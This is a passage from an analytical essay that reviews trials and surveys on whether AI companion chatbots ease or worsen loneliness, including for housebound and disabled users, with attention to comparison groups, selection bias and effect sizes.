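Fifteen minutes is too short for strangers to get to know each other well, but a trial by Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues gave people two weeks. The University of British Columbia describes it in a release titled *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*. The researchers recruited 296 first-semester students and randomly assigned them to one of three daily activities. Some texted a fellow first-year student picked at random. Others chatted with Sam, a chatbot the researchers had built to act like a caring friend. The rest wrote one sentence a day in a diary. Everyone filled in the UCLA loneliness scale before the trial and again on day 15.

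Only the students who texted another student became less lonely. Those who chatted with Sam ended up about as lonely as those who kept the diary. But they reported less negative mood right after chatting than the diary group did right after writing.

The trial favoured Sam in some respects. According to 404 Media, the researchers told the chatbot to listen actively and show empathy, while the human pairs could message each other however they wanted. Students sent eight to ten messages a day in both kinds of chat. That takes much more activity than writing a sentence in a diary, so if a daily routine alone helped, the chatbot group should have benefited at least as much as the diary group. Sam also expressed more empathy than the human partners did. Li suggests that students lacked the chance to give something back, and they did express much less empathy towards Sam than towards each other.

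The human pairs had an advantage largely unrelated to their conversations. Petrova (2026) reports in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* that they met briefly in person before texting, and that a third of them swapped contact details at the end. A fellow student can also invite you to a study group. So the alternative to Sam was the start of an acquaintance with somebody nearby, which is worth more than two weeks of messages.

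UBC's release says that the study doesn't show that chatbots are harmful or make people lonelier. That is right if the comparison is with the diary or with how the students felt at the start. But compared with being given a fellow student to talk to, students who got Sam apparently missed out on a fall in loneliness. On the counterfactual comparative account, being given Sam instead therefore harmed them, even though the chatbot group didn't get lonelier on average. Most people would probably call this a failure to benefit them rather than a harm, which is the same objection that the example of Batman's golf clubs raises against the account.

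With roughly 100 people in each group, a trial like this has about an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations, and it could easily miss a smaller benefit or harm. Most of the students also felt little loneliness to begin with, so there wasn't much for Sam to relieve.

Dunn, the senior author, warned against applying the result to everyone. She said university students have many opportunities to socialise, so AI companions could still be valuable for more isolated people, such as elderly adults. The trial supports her caution more than it supports any prediction about how isolated people would do. Ben doesn't live in a hall of residence with hundreds of people who are also looking for friends, but he could text a stranger without leaving home. The researchers found the students their texting partners, and somebody could do the same for Ben, so for him the trial's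 human alternative is like the visitor the town could send.

### Word games

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) compared a companion chatbot with a solitary pastime. The researchers recruited 183 adults online and randomly assigned them to chat with Replika, a companion app, or play *New York Times* word games such as Wordle and Connections. Both groups were asked to do this for at least 10 minutes a day for 21 days. Participants did so 6.6 days a week on average, and the researchers checked their screenshots. The analysis covers the 155 who finished, 78 with the chatbot and 77 with the games.

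The games are a careful choice of comparison. Like Replika, they involve typing alone on a device, offer something new each day and come from a platform that advertises subscriptions. Replika adds conversation with something that responds like a companion. The comparison is much like the one between Ben's chatbot and a radio play.

Guingrich and Graziano found no significant difference in loneliness, measured with the full 20-item UCLA scale, or in social health, measured with a questionnaire about belonging and satisfaction with relationships. They did find a temporary difference in how much people wanted company, support or someone to talk to at that moment. On a scale from 1 to 5, the chatbot group averaged 1.95 on day 7 and the games group 1.46. The gap was similar on day 14 and had gone by day 21. It could mean that talking to Replika made people want more company, or that it left them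 wanting human company instead.

The trial found no difference in loneliness, but with groups of 78 and 77 people it would usually miss a difference much smaller than 0.45 standard deviations. The result also can't show whether both activities helped, both hurt or neither did anything, because the two groups would look alike in each case.

Within the chatbot group, people who saw Replika as more humanlike also reported that it had done more good for their relationships with family and friends. The correlation was 0.61 on day 7 and 0.71 on day 21. But seeing Replika as humanlike was not significantly related to scores on the social health questionnaire. Someone who says a chatbot has helped her friendships is comparing them with what she thinks they would have been like without it. She may be right, but people who like a chatbot have a reason to give it credit.

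Guingrich and Graziano also looked at vulnerable participants, identified by loneliness, low self-esteem, mental health conditions and similar measures. The 31 vulnerable people in the chatbot group didn't report larger effects on their social lives than the other 47. This is only partly reassuring, because estimating harm to vulnerable chatbot users would require comparing them with vulnerable people who played the games.

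Four weeks after the trial ended, the researchers asked participants whether they had kept using the games or Replika. Sixty-five people from each group replied. In the games group, 40 had played at some point since the trial, compared with 14 in the Replika group who had used Replika again.

### Ordinary life

The remaining comparison is with whatever people would have done anyway. Two trials used it, with opposite results.

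De Freitas and colleagues ran the first trial, in April 2024. For seven days, one group chatted with Jessie for 15 minutes a day and rated their loneliness before and after each chat. The comparison group only rated their loneliness once a day, which took a minute and a half, and otherwise lived as usual. By then Jessie ran on a preview version of GPT-4 and could remember earlier conversations. The analysis covers the 314 people in the chatbot group and 362 in the comparison group who completed all seven days.

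Over the week, loneliness averaged 36.64 before a chat and 30.74 after it, a drop of a fifth of a standard deviation. Ratings after a chat were also lower than the comparison group's, and the difference was statistically significant on four of the seven days. So a chat with Jessie made people less lonely than they would have been at that moment without it.

It is much less clear whether chatting reduced loneliness for the rest of the day. The comparison group's loneliness scores averaged 37.13, 34.99 and 33.12 on days 2, 3 and 5, or about 35.1 overall, which is no higher than the chatbot group's weekly average of 36.64 before its chats. Loneliness declined over the week in both groups, and at least as steeply among those who only filled in the survey. If relief from Monday's chat had lasted until Tuesday, the chatbot group should have started Tuesday's chat less lonely than the comparison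 group, but it doesn't seem to have. The abstract of the version in the *Journal of Consumer Research*, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), accordingly describes "momentary reductions in loneliness after use".

The dropout rate was higher in the chatbot group (23 percent) than in the comparison group (14 percent), probably because chatting took far more time. People who disliked Jessie may have been more likely to leave, which would make the chatbot's results look better than they were. De Freitas and colleagues got similar results when they included the dropouts and when they matched the two groups on demographics.

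The second trial was much larger, with 12,365 people according to Osmonbekov (2026) in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked half of these French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with a generative AI tool for 28 days, while the other half carried on as usual. Those who got the request ended the month lonelier, less satisfied with their lives and more depressed. They also became more isolated, eating more dinners alone and, Osmonbekov reports, spending less time with friends and family.

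The participants rated the conversations as pleasant. Like Ana, they could enjoy their time with a chatbot and still be worse off because of it.

Under the instructions in the trial's *Questionnaire*, people in the chatbot group could use any tool and talk for any length of time, as long as they discussed their personal life, such as their day, feelings, goals or worries. People in the comparison group were to use AI as they normally did and note each day whether they had discussed anything personal with it. The trial therefore compared these assigned conversations with people's usual chatbot use, which was none for some and may have been heavy for others.

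In their *Pre-Analysis Plan* (2026), Fréget and colleagues set out in advance how they would calculate the effect:

Y_i2 = α + βT_i + γY_i1 + X_i1′θ + ε_i2

Y_i2 is person *i*'s score after four weeks, on loneliness for example, and Y_i1 is their score at the start. T_i is 1 for people who were asked to chat and 0 for everyone else. X_i1 stands for background facts such as age, education and household size. α, γ and θ are constants to estimate, and ε_i2 is the part of the final score that the other terms don't explain. β is the average effect of being asked to chat on the final score, comparing people who started out alike.

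β is the effect of the request to chat, so it includes people who ignored that request. Someone who agreed to chat daily and never did still counts in the chatbot group, and someone who chatted every night without being asked still counts in the comparison group. This keeps the comparison fair, but it means that β measures the effect of the additional conversations the request produced. If the request had raised the average from 5 days of personal conversation to 20 (invented figures), β would be the effect of about 15 extra days. The researchers never saw the conversations and relied on people's own counts of the days they had them.

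The abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size, and a trial this large can detect effects too small to matter much in anyone's life. In the trial's registration, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), Fréget and colleagues calculated that the study could detect an effect of 0.06 standard deviations if 8,000 people completed it. If life satisfaction scores, which run from 0 to 10, have a standard deviation of 2, that effect is 0.12 points. A change that small could matter across a population, but few people would notice it in their own lives.

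The conversations could have made people lonelier in at least two ways, and the plan described both beforehand. One is rumination, where talking about a problem every day keeps it in mind without solving it. The other is displacement, where a chatbot replaces human contact because it is more convenient. Fréget told Osmonbekov that some conversations might reinforce grievances and leave a person slightly less inclined to call somebody or go out to dinner. The extra dinners eaten alone could therefore reflect either displacement or this kind of rumination, since people who feel worse may go out less.

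Nobody told the French comparison group to spend time on their feelings and worries each day. If doing that makes people feel worse, some of the harm would also have occurred with a notebook. Adding a group who wrote a daily diary about their personal lives would have separated the effect of the chatbot from the effect of the topic.

As with Ana and Ben, an average like β can also hide people whom the chatbot helped. Fréget and colleagues planned to compare people who started out more and less lonely, split at 5 on a loneliness scale from 3 to 9. That would help, but it wouldn't quite show how people like Ben fared, because loneliness differs from isolation. The plan's subgroups include age, remote work and whether people live with a partner, but not how much contact they have with others.

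### What the comparison explains

The table lists the trials' results by what the other group did.

| Trial | Comparison condition | Population | Chatbot use | Result for the chatbot group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | Typing with a stranger | US online workers | 15 minutes, once | Loneliness fell about as much |
| De Freitas and colleagues | YouTube | US online workers | 15 minutes, once | Loneliness fell more, but the gap could be luck |
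| De Freitas and colleagues | Doing nothing | US online workers | 15 minutes, once | Loneliness fell, while it rose in the comparison group |
| Li and colleagues (UBC) | Texting a fellow student | First-semester students | 8 to 10 messages a day for 2 weeks | Loneliness didn't fall, while it did with a fellow student |
| Li and colleagues (UBC) | One-sentence diary | First-semester students | 8 to 10 messages a day for 2 weeks | No difference in loneliness, but less negative mood after chatting |
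| Guingrich and Graziano | Word games | Adults recruited online | At least 10 minutes a day for 3 weeks | No significant difference in loneliness or social health |
| De Freitas and colleagues | Ordinary life, with a daily rating | US online participants | 15 minutes a day for 1 week | Less lonely just after chatting |
| Fréget and colleagues | Ordinary life, with a daily log | French adults | At least one personal conversation a day for 4 weeks | More loneliness, depressive affect and dinners alone; lower life satisfaction |

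The choice of comparison explains differences within a trial well, because everything else stays the same. Fifteen minutes with Jessie had no benefit compared with talking to a stranger, but a large benefit compared with sitting in an empty room. Sam did as well as a diary and worse than a fellow student. The choice of comparison also probably explains part of why De Freitas and colleagues found a benefit against doing nothing while the French trial found harm. Ordinary life for most French adults includes family dinners, which a chatbot can displace, while a person sitting alone in silence has no company to lose.

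Trials that use much the same comparison can still disagree. De Freitas and colleagues and Li's team both compared a chatbot with a stranger, but only Li's team found the stranger better. Part of the explanation is that a fellow student you text for two weeks is a better alternative than a paid stranger you never hear from again, so "a person" covers two rather different values of *c*. The other part is timing, since De Freitas and colleagues asked how lonely people felt as soon as they stopped typing, while Li's team asked after two weeks.

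De Freitas told a seminar in Bangkok that a chatbot reduced loneliness more than journaling did, according to a summary by the business school Sasin, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025). Li's team found no difference between the two over a fortnight. But its students felt better straight after chatting with Sam, the chatbot, than after writing in their diaries, so the two teams may agree about the immediate effect and differ only because Li's team also measured the longer one.

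The two comparisons with ordinary life are the hardest to reconcile. One found less loneliness and the other found more. The instructions given to the comparison groups can't explain the difference, since both groups mostly lived as they would have anyway. The trials differed in almost everything else. The Americans used Jessie, a chatbot instructed to be caring, and could talk about anything. The French participants used whatever tool they liked but had to talk about their personal lives. One trial lasted a week and the other four weeks.

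The choice of outcome seems the likeliest explanation here too. The French participants reported how lonely they had felt over the previous two weeks and how often they had eaten alone in the previous seven days. Somebody could feel less lonely for an hour after each chat and still have a lonelier month because she skipped a few dinners with other people. If so, both results are correct, and W_i(use) − W_i(c) has a different sign for the hour and for the month. Nobody has tested this directly, which would require asking the same people both questions in one trial.

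Sample size explains some of the remaining disagreement. If the French effects were a tenth of a standard deviation, the word-game and student trials were probably too small to detect them, so their null results don't contradict the French results.

The effect also depends on who is studied, but the evidence for this is thin. According to Sasin's summary, lonelier people benefited more from the chatbot, and Stanford Social Innovation Review also reports a benefit among people who felt lonelier beforehand. But people with high loneliness scores have more room to improve, and some scored high only because they were having a bad day and would have improved anyway. Even if the pattern is real, it concerns people who felt lonely, many of whom may have had plenty of contact with others.

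### Short doses and assigned use

None of these trials tested heavy use. The longest fixed usage time was 15 minutes a day, a twentieth of Jill Smola's five hours with ElliQ. Birk and colleagues cite phone data from more than 6,000 young people in the US. Median use of generative AI apps was under a minute a day, but a small group spent more than 40 minutes a day on them. Fifteen minutes is a lot for the typical person in that sample, but far less than the heaviest users spend.

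These results can't safely be extrapolated to heavy use. De Freitas and colleagues found that people who sent more messages had slightly larger drops in loneliness, but participants chose how many to send, and people who enjoy a chat probably both write more and feel better. Several hours a day could also have effects that 15 minutes can't, such as taking up time when friends would have called, but someone with no one to call might keep benefiting for hours.

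The trials also assigned people to use a chatbot, which could shift the results in either direction compared with chosen use. People who choose when to chat can do it on evenings when nobody is free. People who have promised researchers a daily conversation must also chat on evenings when they could see someone, so assigned use may displace more time with other people than the same amount of chosen use would. But people may also choose a chatbot because they would rather avoid others, in which case chosen use could displace more of that time.

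Trials that assign people to use a chatbot include many who would never have chosen to use one. The French researchers supplied a video for participants who had never used such a tool. After the word-game trial, when payments had ended, 51 of the 65 respondents from the Replika group reported no further use. Heavy users are presumably more like the other 14. An experiment can include people more like them by recruiting existing AI users and having them stop. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), two weeks without AI reduced loneliness. Otherwise, researchers have to observe people who use chatbots by choice, and give up the random assignment that made the two groups alike.

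## What studies of people who already use chatbots can show

The easiest way to study heavy use is to find people who already use chatbots a lot and ask how lonely they are. They are often lonelier than other people. As with the Gallup survey of young people, though, this link alone doesn't show that chatbots made them lonelier, because it can appear even when chatbots make people less lonely.

### Selection and reverse causation

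Selection means that people who choose heavy use already differ from those who don't. In an invented example, a town has 100 people with few friends and 100 with many, and most of the heavy chatbot users have few friends. Heavy use makes anyone one point less lonely on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Group | Loneliness without heavy use | Loneliness with heavy use | Number of heavy users | Number of others |
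|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people with few friends | 7 | 6 | 80 | 20 |
| 100 people with many friends | 3 | 2 | 20 | 80 |

A researcher who surveys the town will find that the heavy users average 5.2 (80 sixes and 20 twos) and everyone else averages 3.8 (20 sevens and 80 threes). The heavy users are 1.4 points lonelier, even though the chatbot helped every one of them.

Let L_i(use) be person *i*'s loneliness with heavy use and L_i(c) their loneliness without it. The gap in the survey is then the sum of two parts:

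observed gap = average of [L_i(use) − L_i(c)] among heavy users + [average L_i(c) among heavy users − average L_i(c) among everyone else]

The first part is the chatbot's effect, −1. The second is selection. Without the chatbot, the heavy users would have averaged 6.2, which is 2.4 points above everyone else. The survey measures only the sum of the two parts, 1.4. Surveying two million people instead of 200 would make that figure more precise, but it would still have the wrong sign as an estimate of the chatbot's effect.

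If the researcher also asks about friends, she can compare heavy users who have few friends with others who have few friends (6 against 7), and do the same for people with many (2 against 3). Both comparisons give the right answer. But adjustment works only if she has measured everything that affects both use and loneliness. Asking about friends may not reveal a recent bereavement, or an illness that keeps someone at home. Adjustment can also hide real harm. If heavy use makes people lose friends, comparing only people with the same number of friends leaves that loss out.

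Selection can also make chatbots look less harmful than they are. If busy, sociable office workers used chatbots most, heavy users could be less lonely than other people even if the chatbots made them lonelier.

Reverse causation, where loneliness leads to chatbot use rather than the other way round, can happen within one person's life. Suppose Ben chats for an hour on evenings when his sister rings, and for five hours when she doesn't and he feels lonelier. His diary would show more loneliness on days of heavy use, though the chatbot may be helping him on those days. So comparing a person with himself removes fixed differences between people, but it doesn't show whether the loneliness or the chatting came first.

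Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2024), in *Chatbot Companionship*, surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and built a statistical model that explained about half of the variation in their loneliness. The amount of use did not directly predict loneliness, but neuroticism, social network size and problematic use did, among other factors. This fits the idea that heavy users are lonelier mainly because of who they are. However, if heavy use leads to problematic use, and problematic use makes people lonelier, a model that includes both may attribute the harm to problematic use and miss the role of heavy use.

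### Minutes of use in the OpenAI and MIT trial

The 2025 trial by Fang and colleagues is easy to misread because it contains both an experiment and a correlation. The researchers had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks and randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Differences between these groups are experimental results. For example, people who had to discuss personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than people who could talk about anything.

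A different finding made the news. Fortune China (2025) led with the possibility that ChatGPT was making its most loyal users lonelier, and quoted the researchers' abstract, which linked higher daily use to more loneliness, dependence and problematic use, and to less socialising. But participants decided for themselves how long to talk, so those who talked longest may have been the ones with the least to do in the evenings. Although it comes from a trial, the link between minutes and loneliness is a correlation, open to the same doubts as a survey of the invented town.

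Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start would help with those doubts but not remove them, because somebody whose flatmate moves out in the second week will become lonelier and probably chat more, whatever her score on the first day. The random assignment doesn't easily solve the problem either. If an engaging voice kept people talking for longer and they also became lonelier, the voice itself might be responsible, rather than the extra time. A trial of heavy use would have to assign how long people chat, say 10 minutes a day for some and two hours for others. It would also need a group without a chatbot, which this trial lacked.

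In OpenAI's companion analysis, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used automated classifiers to look for emotional content in nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions and also surveyed users. A small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. This finding helps show where to look for harm, because an average over all users would mostly describe people who ask about recipes and code. But chat logs can't show how users would have fared without a chatbot.

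### Following people over time

If researchers question the same people repeatedly, they can at least see whether a rise in loneliness tends to come before or after a rise in chatbot use. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, did this with more than 2,000 adults over 12 months. (Dunn was also the senior author of the student texting trial.)

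*Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the study, which surveyed 2,149 people in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia up to four times, four months apart. Their average age was 40. In each survey, participants reported how often they had used chatbots for social purposes since the previous one, including for conversation, companionship and advice on life decisions. Between 26 and 30 percent said they had. They also rated how emotionally isolated they had felt, which is a measure of loneliness.

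In simplified form, an analysis of such data estimates two equations, where L_t is loneliness and U_t is social chatbot use at survey *t*:

L_{t+1} = a + b·L_t + c·U_t + error

U_{t+1} = d + e·U_t + f·L_t + error

Folk and Dunn found evidence that lonelier people go on to use chatbots more (a positive *f*) and that people who use chatbots more go on to become lonelier than their earlier loneliness would predict (a positive *c*). In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn calls the first result intuitive and the second more surprising and important.

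However, the second result depended on the questionnaire. When Folk and Dunn replaced the single question about emotional isolation with a broader and more stable measure of social connection, chatbot use no longer significantly predicted a loss of connection, though people who felt less connected still went on to use chatbots more.

A single question picks up passing moods, so chatbot use might affect how isolated people feel without affecting their relationships much. The harm could also be real but missed by the broader measure, which hardly changes over four months. Or the result on the single question may be due to chance. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, and Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution.

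The finding that lonely people turn to chatbots is better supported, since it held on both measures. It also gives the most reason to doubt simple surveys, because it means that the kind of selection in the invented town really happens.

Chatbot use can come before loneliness without causing it. A woman might learn in March that her closest friend will emigrate that summer, start confiding in a chatbot in April, and be lonelier by August. Her friend's emigration would explain both the chatbot use and the loneliness. The researchers asked about major events such as relocations, breakups and new babies, and Hedrih reports that these weren't followed by more chatbot use. That makes the most obvious explanations of this kind less likely, but the questions could have missed a friend's move, a dispute at work or a slowly worsening illness. Only 979 participants, fewer than half, completed all four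 surveys, and people whose lives were getting much worse may have been among those who stopped answering.

Another approach is to pair each new user of a companion chatbot with people who looked similar beforehand but didn't start using one, and then compare how the two groups change:

effect ≈ (users after − users before) − (comparison group after − comparison group before)

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, applied this method to Reddit users' posts and also conducted interviews. After people started using AI companions, their posts contained more language about loneliness and suicidal thoughts, but also expressed more feeling and showed more attention to other people.

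The subtraction removes any difference between the groups that stays the same over time, such as one always having been gloomier, but not the effect of whatever prompted someone to download a companion that month. Two people may write similar posts until one gets divorced, and the divorced one is then more likely to try Replika. Posts are also an imperfect measure of wellbeing, because someone who has got used to talking about loneliness might write about it more without feeling lonelier.

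### Users with few close ties

Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (August 2026) reports that intense chatbot use among people with smaller social networks was associated with poor wellbeing, especially when they were mainly looking for companionship. This seems to contradict a popular defence of companion chatbots, which is that they help isolated people most because those people have the least to lose.

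*The Rise of AI Companions*, by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), reports a survey of 1,131 American users of Character.AI, an app on which people talk to invented or imitated characters. A version of the paper appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026. About 12 percent said companionship was their main reason for using chatbots, but 51 percent described their favourite chatbot in words such as "friend" or "romantic partner". The researchers measured wellbeing with six questions on topics such as life satisfaction, loneliness and belonging. They measured social networks by asking how many relatives and how many friends a person could talk to about private matters.

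People who came mainly for companionship scored 0.47 points lower on wellbeing than people who came for other reasons. People with fewer close ties were also more likely to come for companionship, so selection must account for some of this gap. In a model that included the number of close ties, the gap shrank to 0.22. (That model also left out how intensely people used chatbots, so the number of ties may not explain the whole reduction.)

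The claim about people with small networks doesn't hold up well against the researchers' own estimates. With intensity of use (I) and the number of close ties (N) both measured in standard deviations from the average, one of their models predicts that a person's wellbeing will differ from the average by

0.24·I + 0.51·N − 0.11·I·N

The table applies this to people who are one standard deviation above or below the average on each.

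| | Less intense use | More intense use |
|---|---|---|
| Few close ties | −0.86 | −0.16 |
| Many close ties | +0.38 | +0.64 |

Intense users with few ties have lower wellbeing than intense users with many (−0.16 against +0.64), but much higher wellbeing than less intense users with few ties (−0.86). The second comparison, along the top row, is the relevant one for judging whether chatbots are bad for people with few friends, and the difference there is larger than it is for people with many ties. Stanford HAI's description is accurate only for the first comparison, which mostly shows that friends are good for people.

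This doesn't mean that intense use helps them. Zhang and colleagues measured intensity with seven questions, five of them about emotional connection to chatbots and how much a part of daily life they had become. People who are pleased with their chatbots may be more cheerful generally. Only one question was about time per day, so intense use in this study isn't the same as heavy use.

The 0.22-point gap in wellbeing for people who come for companionship was about 0.07 points wider for those one standard deviation below the average number of ties, and 0.07 points narrower for those one above. That difference could easily be chance (p = 0.51). The researchers also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, and found the data 6.55 times as likely if the gap doesn't depend on ties as if it does. These estimates don't support the 2025 abstract's claim that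 people who lack strong human support in particular fare worse.

Zhang and colleagues' claim that more intense companionship use goes with lower wellbeing needs a similar correction. In their model, wellbeing was 0.29 points higher for each additional standard deviation of intensity among people who came for other reasons. Among people who came mainly for companionship, the difference was about zero (0.29 − 0.30). So the gap between the groups widened with intensity because heavier users in the other group scored higher. It didn't widen when the researchers instead classified people by how they described their favourite chatbot.

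The pattern was steeper for self-disclosure. Among people who came for companionship, those more willing to share personal matters with chatbots had clearly lower wellbeing. In the transcripts that some participants donated, the most revealing conversations were often about emotional distress, and 18 percent involved suicidal thoughts. Reverse causation is a natural explanation, since most people who tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts were presumably unhappy before they opened the app.

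Companionship users with few ties scored lower than other people with few ties, and the gap was about the same among people with many ties. This is still some evidence against the idea that isolated people benefit most. If a companion helped people like Ben much more than people like Ana, we might expect companionship users with few ties to compare well with other people who have few ties.

But the results can't refute the idea either. Among people with few friends, those who go to a chatbot for company may be the ones most bothered by having so few, and they would then score lower than the rest even if the chatbot cheered them up. Everyone in the survey used Character.AI, so it can only compare using the app for company with using it for fun or out of curiosity, not with going without. Having few confidants is also different from being isolated. A young man with two close friends may see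 them every day, and Jill Smola may have several people she could confide in by phone. Only 7 percent of the sample was over 50.

### Two weeks without AI

Dora Zhao and colleagues ran the experiment in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* between May and July 2026, with 625 ChatGPT users in the United States. All had used it for at least a month, and for at least 15 minutes a day.

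The researchers randomly assigned 306 people to stop using AI assistants for 14 days and 319 to stop for a single day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and could also detect messages that people sent to ChatGPT from their phones. Asking the second group to stop for one day, rather than not at all, made the two groups' experiences more alike. This was meant to make people less likely to guess which answers the researchers hoped for, or to drop out because of their group.

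The groups' roles are the reverse of those in trials that introduce people to a chatbot. The one-day group soon went back to its normal habits, so it shows how people fare with AI. The two-week group shows how they fare with the alternative, which is whatever they did instead, such as searching the web, asking a colleague or leaving the task undone.

Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group (p = 0.028). The p-value implies a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.19, so the true effect could be close to zero or about twice the estimate. The researchers had chosen the sample size to detect an effect of 0.3.

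| Outcome | Effect of two weeks without AI, in standard deviations | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | Yes |
| In-person interactions | +0.18 | Yes |
| Social support | +0.10 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 | No |
| Time spent socialising | +0.13 | No, though the gap between the groups grew over the two weeks |
| Time spent working | −0.05 | No |

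The experiment found that people saw more of each other and felt a little less lonely, but it found no significant effect on their emotional state or general psychological wellbeing. Whether their usual AI use was harming them therefore depends on how much loneliness counts in W when mood stays the same.

It may seem odd that giving up ChatGPT would affect loneliness, since about 84 percent of participants used it mostly for productivity and only 3 percent of the conversations the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some participants said they had asked relatives for recipes, or discussed ideas with colleagues, when they would normally have asked a chatbot, but only 8 percent of the written answers mentioned this kind of substitution. Around 42 percent described better social interactions, another 42 percent little or no change, and 9 percent worse or mixed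 ones.

The effect is in the same direction as in the French trial by Fréget and colleagues, where people who had to add a daily personal conversation with AI became lonelier. This experiment removed chatbot use instead of adding it. Neither result depends on who chose to use chatbots, so together they are better evidence of harm than any of the surveys. Both results are for average adults with ordinary social lives.

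The most relevant result for heavy use is that the number of minutes a day people said they spent on AI made no difference to how much stopping reduced their loneliness (β = 0.002, p = 0.97). If each additional hour did additional harm, those who gave up more hours should have benefited more from stopping. People are bad at estimating their own screen time, which could hide a real pattern, but the result doesn't support the idea that harm rises steadily with use.

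Account age did matter, with longer-standing users gaining more from stopping (β = −0.109, p = 0.021). The researchers suggest that AI becomes more deeply embedded in people's routines over time. That is plausible, but people chose when to join ChatGPT, so selection is again a possible explanation. Early adopters may, for instance, have more colleagues to turn to, and so gain more when the chatbot is gone.

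Two weeks after the experiment ended, when everyone was free to use AI again, the group that had gone without it for two weeks was still less lonely than the others, by 0.16 standard deviations. About 70 percent of the original participants answered this follow-up survey. The two-week group also said they were using AI less than the others, though usage data from the people who shared it showed no significant difference. The lasting effect could therefore come from lower use, from a new habit of asking people for things, or from differences in who replied.

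More people dropped out of the one-day group, with 74 percent completing the final survey of the main experiment, against about 86 percent of the two-week group. Going without for two weeks took more effort, but people who did it earned an $80 bonus, while the others earned $5.71. If contented people in the one-day group were the most likely to drop out, those who remained would be lonelier than the group as a whole, and stopping would look more helpful than it was. If unhappy people were the most likely to drop out, stopping would look less helpful than it was. The researchers corrected for dropout using what they knew about the participants and got similar estimates. They had also replaced the main analysis they registered in advance with one that used every survey, and they report that an analysis closer to the original plan gave an effect of similar size.

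Of the people in the two-week group who finished, about 19 percent broke the rules at least once. The researchers compared everyone by assigned group, so the effect of actually going without may be somewhat larger than 0.10.

The experiment's greatest limitation for judging heavy use is that it recruited only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Somebody who refuses that offer values a week of AI at more than $40, so the experiment left out the people who would miss it most. A housebound person who talks to a chatbot every night might well refuse, and so might someone who uses it compulsively and would be better off without it. Leaving out the first makes stopping look better than it would be for users overall, and leaving out the second makes it look worse.

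Even a housebound person who accepted the $40 would face a different alternative from most participants, who could ask a colleague or a relative instead of ChatGPT. If Ben gave up his chatbot for two weeks, he would have nobody in the house to ask.

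## Housebound, chronically ill and disabled users

Ben is an invented, extreme case. He can't go out, lives alone and has no visitors. Some real people live like that, but many more have an illness or disability that rules out only some kinds of company. The right comparison for their chatbot use depends on which kinds they can still have.

### What limits the alternatives

The table lists common obstacles and the contact that each tends to leave open.

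| Obstacle | What it can rule out | What it often leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Pain or fatigue | Long visits, trips out | Short calls, messages to answer later |
| Infection risk | Crowded indoor places | Phone, video, meeting outdoors |
| Lack of transport | Anything far from home | Visitors, phone |
| Inaccessible buildings | Some friends' homes, some clubs | Home, accessible venues |
| Communication differences | Phone calls, fast group conversation | Text, people who know the person well |
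| Carers' hours | Evenings, anything spontaneous | Whatever fits the rota |

Obstacles also combine. Someone with severe fatigue may feel well enough for company only in the afternoon, when the carer who helps her dress has already left.

Pain and fatigue can lower the value of an alternative without removing it. Suppose Ben could go to a dinner with friends, which he would rate 7, but would then spend two days in bed, which he would rate 1 each. Those three days total 9, the same as three evenings alone at 3 each, while three evenings with the chatbot at 5 each total 15. Comparing the dinner with a single chatbot evening puts the dinner two points ahead only because it leaves out the two days in bed. The three-day total still undervalues the dinner, though, because it ignores how seeing friends helps keep a friendship alive.

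Other obstacles come from how things are designed and paid for. *The AI Quagmire* (Silverman, Whistler and colleagues, 2026), written for the American Foundation for the Blind, draws on a survey of 1,070 disabled and 665 nondisabled US adults who used AI. One participant who uses a power wheelchair said most self-driving cars don't suit someone who has to get the chair in and out alone. Another couldn't hold a phone and needed a caregiver's help to film a video for a job application. About 28 percent of disabled participants reported that an insurer or doctor had refused them treatment or full payment for it in the past two years, compared with 11 percent of nondisabled participants.

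The same obstacles can make a chatbot less useful. A participant who stutters told Silverman and colleagues that voice systems treat a long pause as the end of a command. For that person, a voice chatbot might be worse than a patient friend on the phone or a chatbot that accepts typing.

### How many people are housebound

*Homebound Older Adults* (Fons, Vences and colleagues, 2025) counts people as homebound if they never or rarely went outside in the past month. By that definition, 4.9 percent of Americans aged 65 and over on Medicare, the public health insurance programme, were homebound in 2022, or somewhat under three million people. A further 11.6 percent went out only two to four days a week, according to *Associations of Homebound State in Older Adults With Neighborhood Social Cohesion*.

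Looser definitions give larger figures. *Digital Divide Among Homebound and Semi-Homebound Older Adults* cites 16.2 percent for 2019, which includes people who go out only with help or with difficulty. Leff, Ornstein and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence of Robust Older Adults Among Homebound Older Adults*, put the number at over seven million, presumably because they also count some of these people. None of the figures covers anyone under 65, such as a 30-year-old who is bedbound with a chronic illness.

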